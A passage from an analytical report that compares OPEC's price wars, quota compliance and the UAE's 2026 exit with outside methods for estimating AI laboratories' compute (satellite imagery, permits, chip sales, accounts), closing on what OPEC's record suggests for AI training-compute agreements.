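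Most analysts at the time thought OPEC was trying to drive shale companies out of business, and some of Naimi's remarks support that view. He said Saudi Arabia's low costs were an advantage it would use, and that efficient producers deserved market share. But in early 2016 he also said, "We have not declared war on shale."

The other explanation is that Saudi Arabia was willing to cut, but not alone. Members had no individual quotas to break in 2014, but they could still leave the cutting to Saudi Arabia, as they had in the early 1980s. Naimi seems to have expected this. He arrived at the last minute for OPEC's meeting in mid-2014, stayed a few hours and suggested meeting only once a year because there was little point in talking. Two days before the November decision, Saudi Arabia, Venezuela, Russia and Mexico met in Vienna and failed to agree on a joint cut.

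The way the price war ended favours this second explanation. Shale output in late 2016 was only about 0.75 mb/d, or 16%, below its early 2015 peak. The oil price at which a typical shale well broke even had fallen by almost half since 2014, to about $40. If Saudi Arabia's aim was to remove shale, it stopped well short. But Russia and most OPEC members, including Iraq, had become willing to share a cut. Two years of low revenue had also made Saudi Arabia keener to settle, so the ending doesn't prove that it would have accepted the same deal in 2014.

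### Behar and Ritz's model

Behar and Ritz asked when defending market share would be more profitable for OPEC. In their model, OPEC can "accommodate" shale by restricting its own output to keep the price high, or "squeeze" shale by pumping until the price falls to shale oil's production cost and shale companies stop producing.

In one of their examples, the world buys 250 − P units of oil at price P. OPEC's oil costs nothing to produce, shale oil costs 50 a unit, and nobody else produces. A squeeze sets the price at 50, so OPEC sells 200 units and earns 10,000 however large the shale industry is. Accommodating earns OPEC less as shale grows:

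| Shale capacity | OPEC's output and the price if it accommodates | Profit if it accommodates | Profit if it squeezes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 15,625 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 115 | 13,225 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 80 | 85 | 7,225 | 10,000 |

In this example, once shale capacity passes 50, OPEC does better to double its output and let the price halve. A small increase in shale capacity can therefore cause a price crash. OPEC earns less after the crash than it did when shale capacity was small, but more than it would by continuing to accommodate shale, so falling revenue alone doesn't show that the 2014 decision was a mistake.

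Behar and Ritz then fitted the model to the market of mid-2014, with costs of $10 a barrel for OPEC and $85 for shale. Accommodating was still the better choice, but any one of these changes would have reversed that:

| What changes | Mid-2014 | Level that triggers a squeeze |
|---|---|---|
| Shale capacity (mb/d) | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| World demand | – | About 3% lower |
| Capacity of other non-OPEC producers (mb/d) | 55.0 | 58.4 |
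| Cost of shale oil ($ a barrel) | 85 | 92 |
| OPEC's pricing power (1 = a perfect cartel) | 0.36 | 0.32 |

The last row suggests that both sides of the dispute over motives can be right. Pricing power represents how well members jointly restrain output, and a drop of about a tenth is enough to make squeezing shale worthwhile even if shale doesn't grow at all. OPEC has less to gain from making room for shale when its members won't share the cuts.

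The model shows that the decision could have been rational, but it is weak evidence of why ministers took it. It treats OPEC as one seller, so it can't represent Saudi Arabia refusing to cut output for Iraq. Behar and Ritz chose the value for pricing power that made the model reproduce OPEC's actual output, rather than using a measured one. With shale's cost set at $85 a barrel, a squeeze would have lowered the oil price only to $85. To get a price of $55, closer to what happened, they had to lower shale's cost to $55 and pricing power to 0.21. They don't claim that theirs is the most likely explanation.

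Falling costs also weakened the squeeze in practice. In the model, if shale capacity reaches 5.5 mb/d but its cost drops by $7, accommodating is again the better choice. American companies cut their costs by far more than that.

### Russia's refusal in March 2020

OPEC+ was already cutting 1.7 mb/d when the pandemic began to reduce demand for oil. In early March 2020 OPEC proposed extending that cut to the end of the year and adding another 1.5 mb/d, of which non-OPEC producers would make 0.5 mb/d. Russia refused on 6 March. The existing cuts were due to expire at the end of the month, and Alexander Novak, then Russia's energy minister, said that from 1 April no country would have to cut output, according to an article archived by News Sniffer.

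Russia had declined to sign a new agreement, as any participant had the right to do. It had not secretly overproduced, so better monitoring could not have prevented the quarrel. Saudi Arabia's response didn't break a quota either, because no quotas were in force by April 2020.

On 7 March Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, cut its April prices by $6 a barrel for Asia, $7 for the United States and $8 for north-western Europe, as Hart Energy reported. Three days later it promised to supply 12.3 mb/d in April, over 25% more than in February. That was above its maximum sustainable capacity, so some of the oil had to come from storage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis escalate oil price war with huge output hike; Russia follows* (2020). OPEC's secondary sources later put Saudi production in April at about 11.6 mb/d, up from roughly 9.7 mb/d in February. Russia said it could add 0.5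 mb/d.

Brent crude closed at $45.27 on 6 March and reopened on the evening of 8 March at $31.02, according to S&P Global (2020). Italy locked down much of its north that weekend, but the Saudi price cuts probably caused most of this fall. They explain much less of the decline that followed, because world demand in April was more than 20 mb/d below normal, about ten times what Saudi Arabia had added to supply. Brent averaged $56 in February, $32 in March and $18 in April.

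Halff (2020) argued on 30 March, in *Saudi-Russia oil war is a game theory masterstroke*, that the price war looked stupid but was rational for Saudi Arabia and Russia, both low-cost producers. The two countries abandoned it within two weeks. After President Trump pressed them to settle, OPEC+ agreed on 12 April to cut production by 9.7 mb/d in May and June, 7.7 mb/d for the rest of 2020 and 5.8 mb/d from January 2021 to April 2022.

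Russia, which had refused its share of a 0.5 mb/d cut, now promised to cut about 2.5 mb/d from a baseline of 11 mb/d. Saudi Arabia accepted the same terms. The price war may have made Russia more willing to agree, but storage tanks around the world were filling up, and within a few weeks many producers would have had to shut wells even without a deal. The baseline made the Saudi cut look larger than it was. Saudi Arabia's quota of 8.5 mb/d was 2.5 mb/d below the baseline and 3.1 mb/d below its April output, but only 1.2 mb/d below its February output.

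### The output increases of 2025

On 3 April 2025, the eight countries then making voluntary cuts agreed to raise their May targets by 411,000 b/d instead of the planned increase of about 137,000 b/d, combining three monthly increases into one. Brent fell by as much as 7.3% that day, to below $70. Trump had announced sweeping tariffs the day before, so the oil decision accounts for only part of the fall.

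Smith, MacDonald and colleagues (2025) reported in *OPEC+ shocks market with plans to boost oil supply, driving down prices* that, according to delegates, the increase was meant to lower the price and punish Kazakhstan and Iraq for overproducing. On the call, the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, called it an "aperitif", with more to come if those countries didn't improve their compliance. In May, Astakhova and Ghaddar (2025) reported in *OPEC+ To Further Speed Up Oil Output Hikes* that the group was threatening to reverse the whole 2.2 mb/d round of voluntary cuts by November, almost a year early, if compliance didn't improve.

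The official statement, as published by Shana (2025), instead cited "continuing healthy market fundamentals and the positive market outlook" and said the increase would give countries an opportunity to speed up their compensation cuts. In May the eight pointed to low oil inventories.

The official reasons don't fit the April decision well, because the price was already falling and the tariffs had just worsened the outlook for demand. But a wish to punish overproducers doesn't explain the later months well. Iraq and Russia improved their compliance, yet the group made the same increase for both June and July, despite Russian reservations. It finished reversing the 2.2 mb/d of cuts in September, two months before the date in the threat, and began reversing the next round in October. Officials had also told reporters that Saudi Arabia wanted to win back market share, and Trump was asking for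 cheaper oil. The group may have timed the first increase to punish overproducers, but it probably kept raising output to regain market share.

The policy also raised the offenders' own quotas, which is odd for a punishment. Output rose less than the headlines suggested. In May the eight countries increased it by 154,000 b/d, according to Nairametrics (2025), partly because Iraq, the UAE and Russia were making compensation cuts. Saudi output averaged 9.47 mb/d over the year, up from 8.98 mb/d in 2024.

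### What happened to overproduction

S&P Global (2025) found that the countries with quotas together overproduced by 319,000 b/d in March and 171,000 b/d in April. Nearly all of the improvement came from a quota increase of about 137,000 b/d in April under the original plan, rather than from lower output. Iraq did cut its output by 20,000 b/d that month, and Kazakhstan by 30,000 b/d.

According to TASS, Iraq went from 72,000 b/d above its plan in April to 53,000 b/d below it in November. Kazakhstan went from 413,000 b/d above its plan to 265,000 b/d above, even though its quota had risen by nearly 100,000 b/d since April. Kazakhstan's energy minister said in April that he would put national interests ahead of the group's.

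Kazakhstan promised to produce 0.55 mb/d below its quota in May 2026, according to a schedule described in Argus' *Opec+ overproducers update compensation plans* (2025). Petroleum Economist estimated that it instead produced 0.27 mb/d above its quota that month. Kazakhstan did comply in December 2025, but only because drones had damaged its export terminal, according to *OPEC’s discipline sets tone for 2026* (ul-Haq and Hickin, 2026).

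A rough calculation suggests why the price fall didn't persuade Kazakhstan to comply. In 2025 it produced about 1.74 mb/d against an average quota of 1.51, and at $65 a barrel the extra 0.23 mb/d brought in about $15 million a day. The price would have to fall by about $10 for Kazakhstan to lose that much on the oil its quota allowed. The same fall would cost Saudi Arabia $90 million a day on its 2024 output, and its extra production in 2025 would recover only about $32 million of that. If Saudi Arabia was going to raise output anyway, Kazakhstan also couldn't have avoided the loss by complying.

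### What each price war achieved

| Episode | Saudi output (mb/d) | Oil price ($ a barrel) | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | 2.5 to 4.7 | 28 to 12 | About a year | Members agreed to cut, then went back to overproducing |
| 2014–16 | 9.6 to 10.5 | Over 100 to under 30 | Two years | Shale output fell by 16% from its peak and Russia joined the cuts |
| 2020 | 9.7 to 11.6 | 56 to 18 | Five weeks | Russia and Saudi Arabia accepted a record cut, largely because of the pandemic |
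| 2025 | 9.0 to 9.5 (yearly averages) | About 75 to under 60 | April to September, for the 2.2 mb/d | Iraq improved and Kazakhstan didn't |

Low prices have done more to bring reluctant producers into new agreements than to make members keep existing ones. The agreements of 1986, 2016 and 2020 all followed a price collapse, although a collapse without a price war would have given producers much the same reason to agree. The evidence that punishment improves compliance is weaker. The best example is Iraq in 2025, but it had already brought its output close to its quota before the first big increase.

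### The UAE leaves

A member that finds its quota too tight can also leave, and the UAE had more reason to leave than most. Its state oil company, ADNOC, said in 2024 that it could produce 4.85 mb/d, but the country's quota for May 2026 would have been 3.45 mb/d. At that quota, almost 30% of the capacity ADNOC reported would have gone unused.

The UAE announced on 28 April 2026 that it would leave OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May. The official statement, carried in Aletihad's *UAE announces decision to exit OPEC and OPEC+* (2026), cited the national interest, investment in domestic energy and a review of production policy and capacity. The energy minister, Suhail al-Mazrouei, said the decision was not political and Saudi Arabia had no part in it.

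The investment is a convincing reason for wanting to leave, but it had been one for years, so it doesn't explain the timing. The UAE's relations with Saudi Arabia had been worsening for other reasons, including the two countries' support for opposing forces in Yemen, according to Michigan Public (2026). Iran, a fellow OPEC member, had also been attacking the UAE with missiles and drones for weeks.

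The war also made leaving OPEC unusually safe. Saudi Arabia usually responds to a defiant producer by flooding the market, but in April 2026 it couldn't get much of its oil out of the Gulf.

By September the UAE was pumping 3.917 mb/d, 15% more than in February, according to OPEC's secondary sources, quoted in the Reuters article *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (MarineLink, 2026). The IEA's estimate was 4.4 mb/d. ADNOC told Reuters that the data were wrong but did not provide other figures.

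Analysts disagree about how much leaving OPEC contributed to the UAE's recovery. Rahul Choudhary of Rystad said it "clearly helped". Richard Bronze of Energy Aspects gave more weight to the UAE's willingness to take risks and restart exports before its neighbours did. Bronze's explanation accounts for most of the recovery, because the other Gulf members, except Oman, were still producing below their quotas, so the quotas weren't limiting them. But if the UAE had stayed and its quota had risen by 2.4% between May and September, as Saudi Arabia's did, its limit would have been about 3.53 mb/d. It could have produced the other 0.39 mb/d only by openly breaking its quota.

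We can use that figure to estimate roughly what it would have taken to deter the exit. Suppose oil costs $90 and, as in the invented example used earlier, 1% more supply lowers the price by 5%. The UAE would earn 3.53 mb/d × $90, or about $318 million a day, inside the group. Outside, its extra oil would lower the price to about $88, and it would earn $346 million a day. To cancel the $28 million gain, the remaining members would have to lower the price to $81 by producing about 1.6 mb/d more for as long as the UAE stayed out. Extra supply moves the price less over several years, so they would need even more over that period.

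Earlier departures had tested the group much less. Qatar left in January 2019, saying it wanted to concentrate on natural gas. It produced little crude, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE had been blockading it since 2017. Ecuador left a year later because it needed revenue, though its latest promised cut was just 16,000 b/d. Its output has fallen since, so the quota can't have been its main problem. Neither country was punished with a price war.

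The UAE was OPEC's third-largest producer in February 2026. Without it, OPEC's share of world crude output falls from 35% to 31%, according to EIA data in the Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026). The UAE was also one of the few members besides Saudi Arabia with much spare capacity. The remaining members therefore have less oil to hold back when the price is low, and Saudi Arabia has one fewer partner that could help it flood the market.

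## Estimating a rival AI laboratory's compute from outside

Outsiders can count much of the oil a country exports but rarely find out how much it could produce. For an AI laboratory, a company or division that develops large AI models, capacity is easier to estimate than use. Satellites can photograph the buildings that house its chips, which gives a fair idea of how much computing the chips could do, but the computing they actually do leaves few traces outside. A competitor or government therefore usually estimates capacity first and then guesses how the laboratory uses it.

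Many of the public estimates come from one non-profit research institute, Epoch AI, which explains its methods in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images but sells its data centre model to companies, according to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

### Chips owned, chips used and operations performed

Laboratories use many kinds of chip, so estimators convert them all into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip:

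H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The peak rate counts 8-bit operations, which are low-precision calculations that developers often use for training. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100. The conversion is rough because chips with the same peak rate can differ in other ways that affect training.

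Even in a common unit, one laboratory can have several very different totals. Epoch AI's figures for Meta around the end of 2024 show how far apart they can be:

| What the estimator counts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips that Meta owned | 829,000 |
| Chips installed and running | 562,000 |
| Chips available to its AI laboratory | 248,000 |
| Cluster it built to train its leading models | 100,000 |
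| Chips in the largest training run it disclosed in 2025 | 32,000 |

The top figure is 26 times the bottom one. Much of Meta's computing power went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements, and some chips had not yet been installed.

The gap is just as large when measured in operations. If the 562,000 running chips achieved 35% of their peak rate, they performed about 1.0 × 10^27 operations a month. A three-month run on 32,000 chips at the same rate would take 1.7 × 10^26 operations, about a sixth of the fleet's monthly total.

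Counting only owned chips would instead underestimate the compute of OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. At the end of 2025, OpenAI owned almost no chips but was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and whether an estimate includes the chips used for this can change a laboratory's total by 10–25%.

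### What the evidence shows and how late it arrives

| Evidence | Delay | Typical error | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and drone images | Short, since estimators can order new ones | Power within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases | Small sites, hidden cooling, who uses the chips |
| Permits and power contracts | Usually none, because they come before the building | Depends on whether plans change | Sites in places that don't publish permits |
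| Chip sales | Quarterly accounts, then up to six months before chips run | About 16% either way for Google's holdings | Smuggled chips and unidentified buyers |
| Company accounts | About four months for Anthropic's 2026 filing | A factor of three if the assumed rental price is wrong | Which chips the money paid for |
| Cloud contracts | Often signed before the capacity exists | Early spending can be a third of the contract's average rate | Customers that suppliers don't name |
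| Official disclosures | Irregular | A factor of 1.1 to 1.7 if it is unclear whether power includes cooling | How the laboratory divides its chips |

From above, an AI data centre looks much like a warehouse, except that it has large cooling units, rows of backup generators and usually an electrical substation. The cooling is the most useful clue, because nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, the number and size of its fans and the space it takes up, and then calculates:

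IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, had seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, which implied 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 MW by standard conversions. But estimating cooling from fans depends on recognising the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, though each can hold tens of thousands of chips. Thermal images from drones can help show whether a finished building is running.

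Permits help estimators forecast a data centre's power capacity. A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and their combined capacity often matches the site's peak power. At the largest AI sites, generator capacity is increasingly well below peak power, so an estimate based on generators alone would understate those sites' power most. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources, including cooling equipment, chips and direct reports of capacity, gave estimates between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

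Chip sales provide a check that doesn't require locating data centres. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half its data centre revenue. Epoch AI (2026) uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, then adjusts the result using each company's capital spending.

Buyers need time to install their chips, however, and when purchases are growing fast, even a short delay means that many of the chips they own are not yet running. Google's holdings grew from about 1.36 million to 4.98 million H100-equivalents during 2025, a factor of 3.66. If growth was steady and every chip took three months to start running, 3.66^(−0.25), or 72%, of the chips would be running at the end of the year. Epoch AI's fuller calculation gives 69%.

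A laboratory that rents its chips leaves a different trail in its accounts. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Neither figure measures the chips it was using in June. For that, an estimator needs its spending on rented compute and a price:

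H100-equivalents = yearly spending ÷ (price per H100-equivalent per hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic was spending $3.58 billion a year on compute at the end of 2024, at a price of $1.95 an hour per H100-equivalent, which gives about 210,000 H100-equivalents.

The assumed price is the weakest part of an estimate that converts spending into compute. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. That comes to $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent, whereas Epoch AI assumed $1.20 to $1.50 for Meta's long contracts in 2025. Dividing Google's payments by the middle of Epoch's range would give about 940,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the likely number.

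Suppliers' accounts can reveal what a customer keeps private. Before Anthropic published its own figures, Cape Fear Advisors argued in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that filings by Anthropic's suppliers and investors already revealed much of this information. Epoch AI used the same method to estimate Meta's spending at the cloud company CoreWeave, with which Meta had signed a contract worth about $2.3 billion a year. In early 2026 two unnamed customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 65% of CoreWeave's revenue, and no other customer provided more than 10%. Meta could therefore have been paying at most $0.8 billion a year, about a third of the contract's average rate.

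### A worked estimate for Colossus

SpaceX owns two data centre campuses near Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. They previously belonged to the AI company xAI, which SpaceX acquired and which is now its laboratory SpaceXAI. In May 2026 SpaceX told investors that the two campuses provided about 1.0 GW of "compute power". By then, on Epoch AI's figures, they had at least 450,000 Nvidia chips, and most of these counts rest on company statements:

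| Chips | Number | IT power per chip (kW) | Total (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Hopper generation | 200,000 | 1.45 | 291 | 200,000 |
| Colossus 1, Blackwell generation | 30,000 | 2.09 | 63 | 76,000 |
| Colossus 2, first group (GB200) | 110,000 | 2.09 | 230 | 278,000 |
| Colossus 2, second group (GB300) | 110,000 | 2.22 | 244 | 278,000 |
| Total | 450,000 | 1.84 (average) | 827 | 832,000 |

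The power figures include each chip's share of its server and an extra 14% for other computing equipment. They make it possible to test how well the site's power predicts its chips:

chips = site power ÷ overhead ÷ power per chip

The overhead factor accounts for cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI normally assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. If SpaceX's 1.0 GW already excluded cooling, the factor should be 1.

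| Overhead | IT power (MW) | Chips at 1.84 kW | Difference from 450,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 714 | 389,000 | −14% |
| 1.2 | 833 | 453,000 | +1% |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 544,000 | +21% |

An overhead of 1.2 fits best, although the phrase "compute power" suggests that SpaceX had excluded cooling. SpaceX may also have included capacity for chips it had not yet installed. The estimate is still within about a fifth of the known number. A real outsider would do somewhat worse, because they would also have to guess the mix of chips.

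Turning chips into operations takes two more assumptions. The 832,000 H100-equivalents have a combined peak rate of 1.65 × 10^21 operations a second. Over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), at 35% of that peak:

1.65 × 10^21 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 4.5 × 10^27 operations

That is the total if all the chips do the same work for the whole period. To estimate the size of one training run, the outsider must also guess what share of the chips it used. The ranges for the last two rows here are assumptions:

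| What is uncertain | Range | Resulting operations (× 10^27) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead | 1.0 to 1.4 | 3.9 to 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Share of peak rate achieved | 20% to 50% | 2.6 to 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Share of chips used for one run | 10% to 60% | 0.4 to 2.7 | 6 |

The wide range for the last row is reasonable. Meta used 32,000 chips for its largest disclosed training run when it had a cluster of 100,000. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and final training runs took less than half of its research compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

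Taking logarithms turns errors that multiply into errors that add, which combine like those in an oil estimate. Suppose an outsider has only images, so the estimate of IT power could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, and the other two ranges are as in the table. If the three errors are independent, the estimate for one run is about 1.0 × 10^27 operations, give or take a factor of 2.9. Learning the exact power would reduce that factor only to 2.7, while learning the share of chips used for the run would reduce it to 1.8.

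Colossus also shows how quickly the user of a site can change. SpaceXAI probably had all of it until May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. By the middle of the year, Epoch AI put the two campuses at about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting Colossus 1 and the chips promised to Google from October leaves SpaceXAI with about 0.84 million, or 60%, before any further expansion. A satellite image could not have shown either transfer. Epoch AI also has trouble identifying users at other sites. Its *Google Omaha* entry estimates that the campus has 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, but labels Google DeepMind's use of them "speculative".

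### Estimates for five laboratories

Epoch AI's estimates of the compute available to five American-owned laboratories at the end of 2025 are:

| Laboratory | Median (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Highest ÷ lowest | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.8 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2.5 | Google's chips and DeepMind's estimated share |
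| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 2.0 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.7 | Meta's chips and the laboratory's estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | 1.3 | Chip counts at Colossus |

The ranges come from a program that draws a value for each uncertain input and calculates the total, repeats this thousands of times, and then discards the highest and lowest 5% of results. The ranges therefore depend on how well Epoch AI judged its own uncertainty, and Epoch AI says some of the inputs are guesswork.

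The two widest ranges belong to the laboratories inside larger companies. Google's total holdings are fairly well known, at 4.25 to 5.85 million H100-equivalents, a factor of 1.4. DeepMind's share of the chips in operation is less certain, at 32% to 67%, a factor of 2.1. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025, but that business also runs DeepMind's models for corporate customers. SemiAnalysis thinks roughly 40% of Google's compute went to DeepMind's training alone. Epoch AI notes that this is hard to reconcile with Google's own figure, because DeepMind's consumer products would need additional compute, leaving little for Google's other services.

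The estimate of Anthropic's capacity starts from a competitor's figure. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI sent investors a memo in April 2026 that put its own 2025 capacity at 1.9 GW and Anthropic's at 1.4 GW. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, so OpenAI had an obvious reason to understate Anthropic's capacity. The spending figures show no sign that it did, because Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year, while the memo credited it with 74% as much power. Anthropic may have got more power for its money by paying less per chip, since it uses many chips designed by Amazon and Google, or it may have added most of its capacity late in the year. Epoch AI's range for Anthropic's capacity was 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

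These estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI published them in September 2026 for the previous December. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. If its capacity is growing at the same rate, it had more than doubled by September, a bigger change than the width of the published range.

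A national or world total is a poor substitute for figures on each laboratory. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The world total was over 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

### Estimates checked against other figures

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, allowed one direct check of leaked spending figures. Earlier reports said the company planned to spend around $6 billion on compute in the second quarter. The actual figure was $5.6 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), so the reports were about 7% too high. This supports using leaked spending figures, but it doesn't test the price used to convert dollars into chips.

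The prospectus also narrowed the larger uncertainty, which was how Anthropic used its compute. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). An outsider who assumed an even split, like OpenAI's in 2025, would have overestimated the compute serving Anthropic's customers by at least half.

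For OpenAI, Epoch AI compared two methods based on different evidence. One starts from the company's power and the other from its reported cloud spending:

| Date | From power (H100-equivalents) | From spending (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 | 506,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1,740,000 | 1,640,000 |

The methods' estimates differ by 6% for 2025 but by about a third for 2024. The close match in 2025 may be partly luck, since each estimate has an uncertainty range of at least 25% in either direction.

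Estimators can also disagree about a single site. Epoch AI lists Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach 1 GW of IT power, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth, according to Data Center Richness's *Data Centers 2026*. This disagreement is useful because the two estimators are not fully independent. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for rental prices and for how Google and Meta divide their chips, so an error in those figures could appear in both sets of estimates, a weakness that OPEC's secondary sources share.

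These comparisons test the inputs to an estimate of a laboratory's total compute. None of them checks the estimate itself against a complete count of the laboratory's chips. The best results come from inputs that were already fairly easy to measure, such as cooling capacity and spending.

### Smuggled chips and remote users

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang had long denied that the company's most advanced chips were being smuggled into China, and still maintained that Nvidia had followed US export rules.

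The testimony also showed how little a manufacturer may know about its chips after selling them. Huang said Nvidia had learned that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, did not want Nvidia to look into some of the chips in its data centres, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is still investigating.

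Smuggling can put chips in the wrong country and under the wrong owner in an estimate, but it doesn't necessarily distort the world total, because Nvidia's revenue includes the original sale. Remote rental causes a different error, because an estimator could record the location and owner of every rented chip correctly and still miss the laboratory that uses them. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

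Smuggled chips can add little to the world's compute but a lot to one laboratory's. Suppose smugglers deliver 200,000 H100s to a laboratory that outsiders credit with 300,000. That is 1.3% of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents, but it gives the laboratory two-thirds more compute than outsiders think. The chips would need about 290 MW of IT power, enough to stand out at a single site, but they would be much harder to find if divided among ten sites of 29 MW each.

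Existing databases leave plenty of room for such a gap. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December that its data centre database covered 46% of the world's operating AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, and it warns that sites under 100 MW could add up to a lot of compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The remaining 29% is more than 4 million H100-equivalents, and *AI Chip Owners* attributes a significant minority of the total to unidentified "Other" customers. Epoch AI relies on third-party estimates for chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, so an error in those estimates would also affect the world total.

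### Compute compared with oil

New capacity takes a long time to build in both industries. The AI sites that Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Cleared land and new roofs show up in free satellite images, so a rival has months of warning before a large site opens.

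Once the site is running, its output is much harder to track than an oilfield's. An oil cargo leaves a port, changes a tanker's draught and arrives at a refinery, where the buyer can identify its grade. A training run produces a file, which the laboratory can copy over a network or keep inside the building, so outsiders have no later shipment against which to check their first estimate.

Compute is easier to estimate than oil output in one respect. Unused chip time is lost, so an estimator doesn't have to account for anything like the oil storage that complicated the dispute over Saudi output in 2025. But a laboratory can switch chips from serving customers to training without moving any hardware. Electricity use is the closest equivalent to tanker traffic, since it can show that chips are running, though not which laboratory is using them or for what.

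The estimates are therefore less precise than those for oil. In the earlier oil example, an analyst could estimate a country's monthly production to within about 6%, with 90% confidence. Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind runs from 36% below the median to 61% above it. The estimate also describes capacity only on 31 December, and a laboratory could start and finish a 90-day training run between one year-end estimate and the next.

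## Which lessons from OPEC carry over to AI agreements

Suppose several AI laboratories, or the states that host them, agree to limit how many operations each laboratory may use to train models in a year. They would need ways to define training, set baselines, grant exemptions, measure compute and respond to violations, and OPEC has tried some version of each.

Divergent Compute's *OPEC for Tokens?* compares OPEC with AI policy. It treats rules that delay new model releases as production quotas, because they keep prices up by slowing the arrival of cheaper, better AI. The verification schemes described below are also published proposals, but the parallels between them and OPEC's ways of policing quotas are inferences from the oil record, and the worked examples are invented.

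### What counts as training

Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, and then fine-tune it, increasingly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. They also use existing models to write new training data, called synthetic data. Running a finished model is called inference. If a laboratory has a limit of 10^27 operations, its compliance could depend entirely on which of these activities count:

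| What the agreement counts | Operations (× 10^27) | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.6 | 60% |
| Also reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning | 1.1 | 110% |
| Also inference that generates synthetic data | 1.4 | 140% |
| Also the experiments that preceded the main run | 1.8 | 180% |

A dispute over which work an AI agreement covers would resemble the one over Nigeria's Agbami field. But Nigeria could only relabel the field's oil, not change what came out of the well, whereas a laboratory can move its work into whichever category the agreement leaves out. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic has warned that a limit on pretraining would give laboratories an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning.

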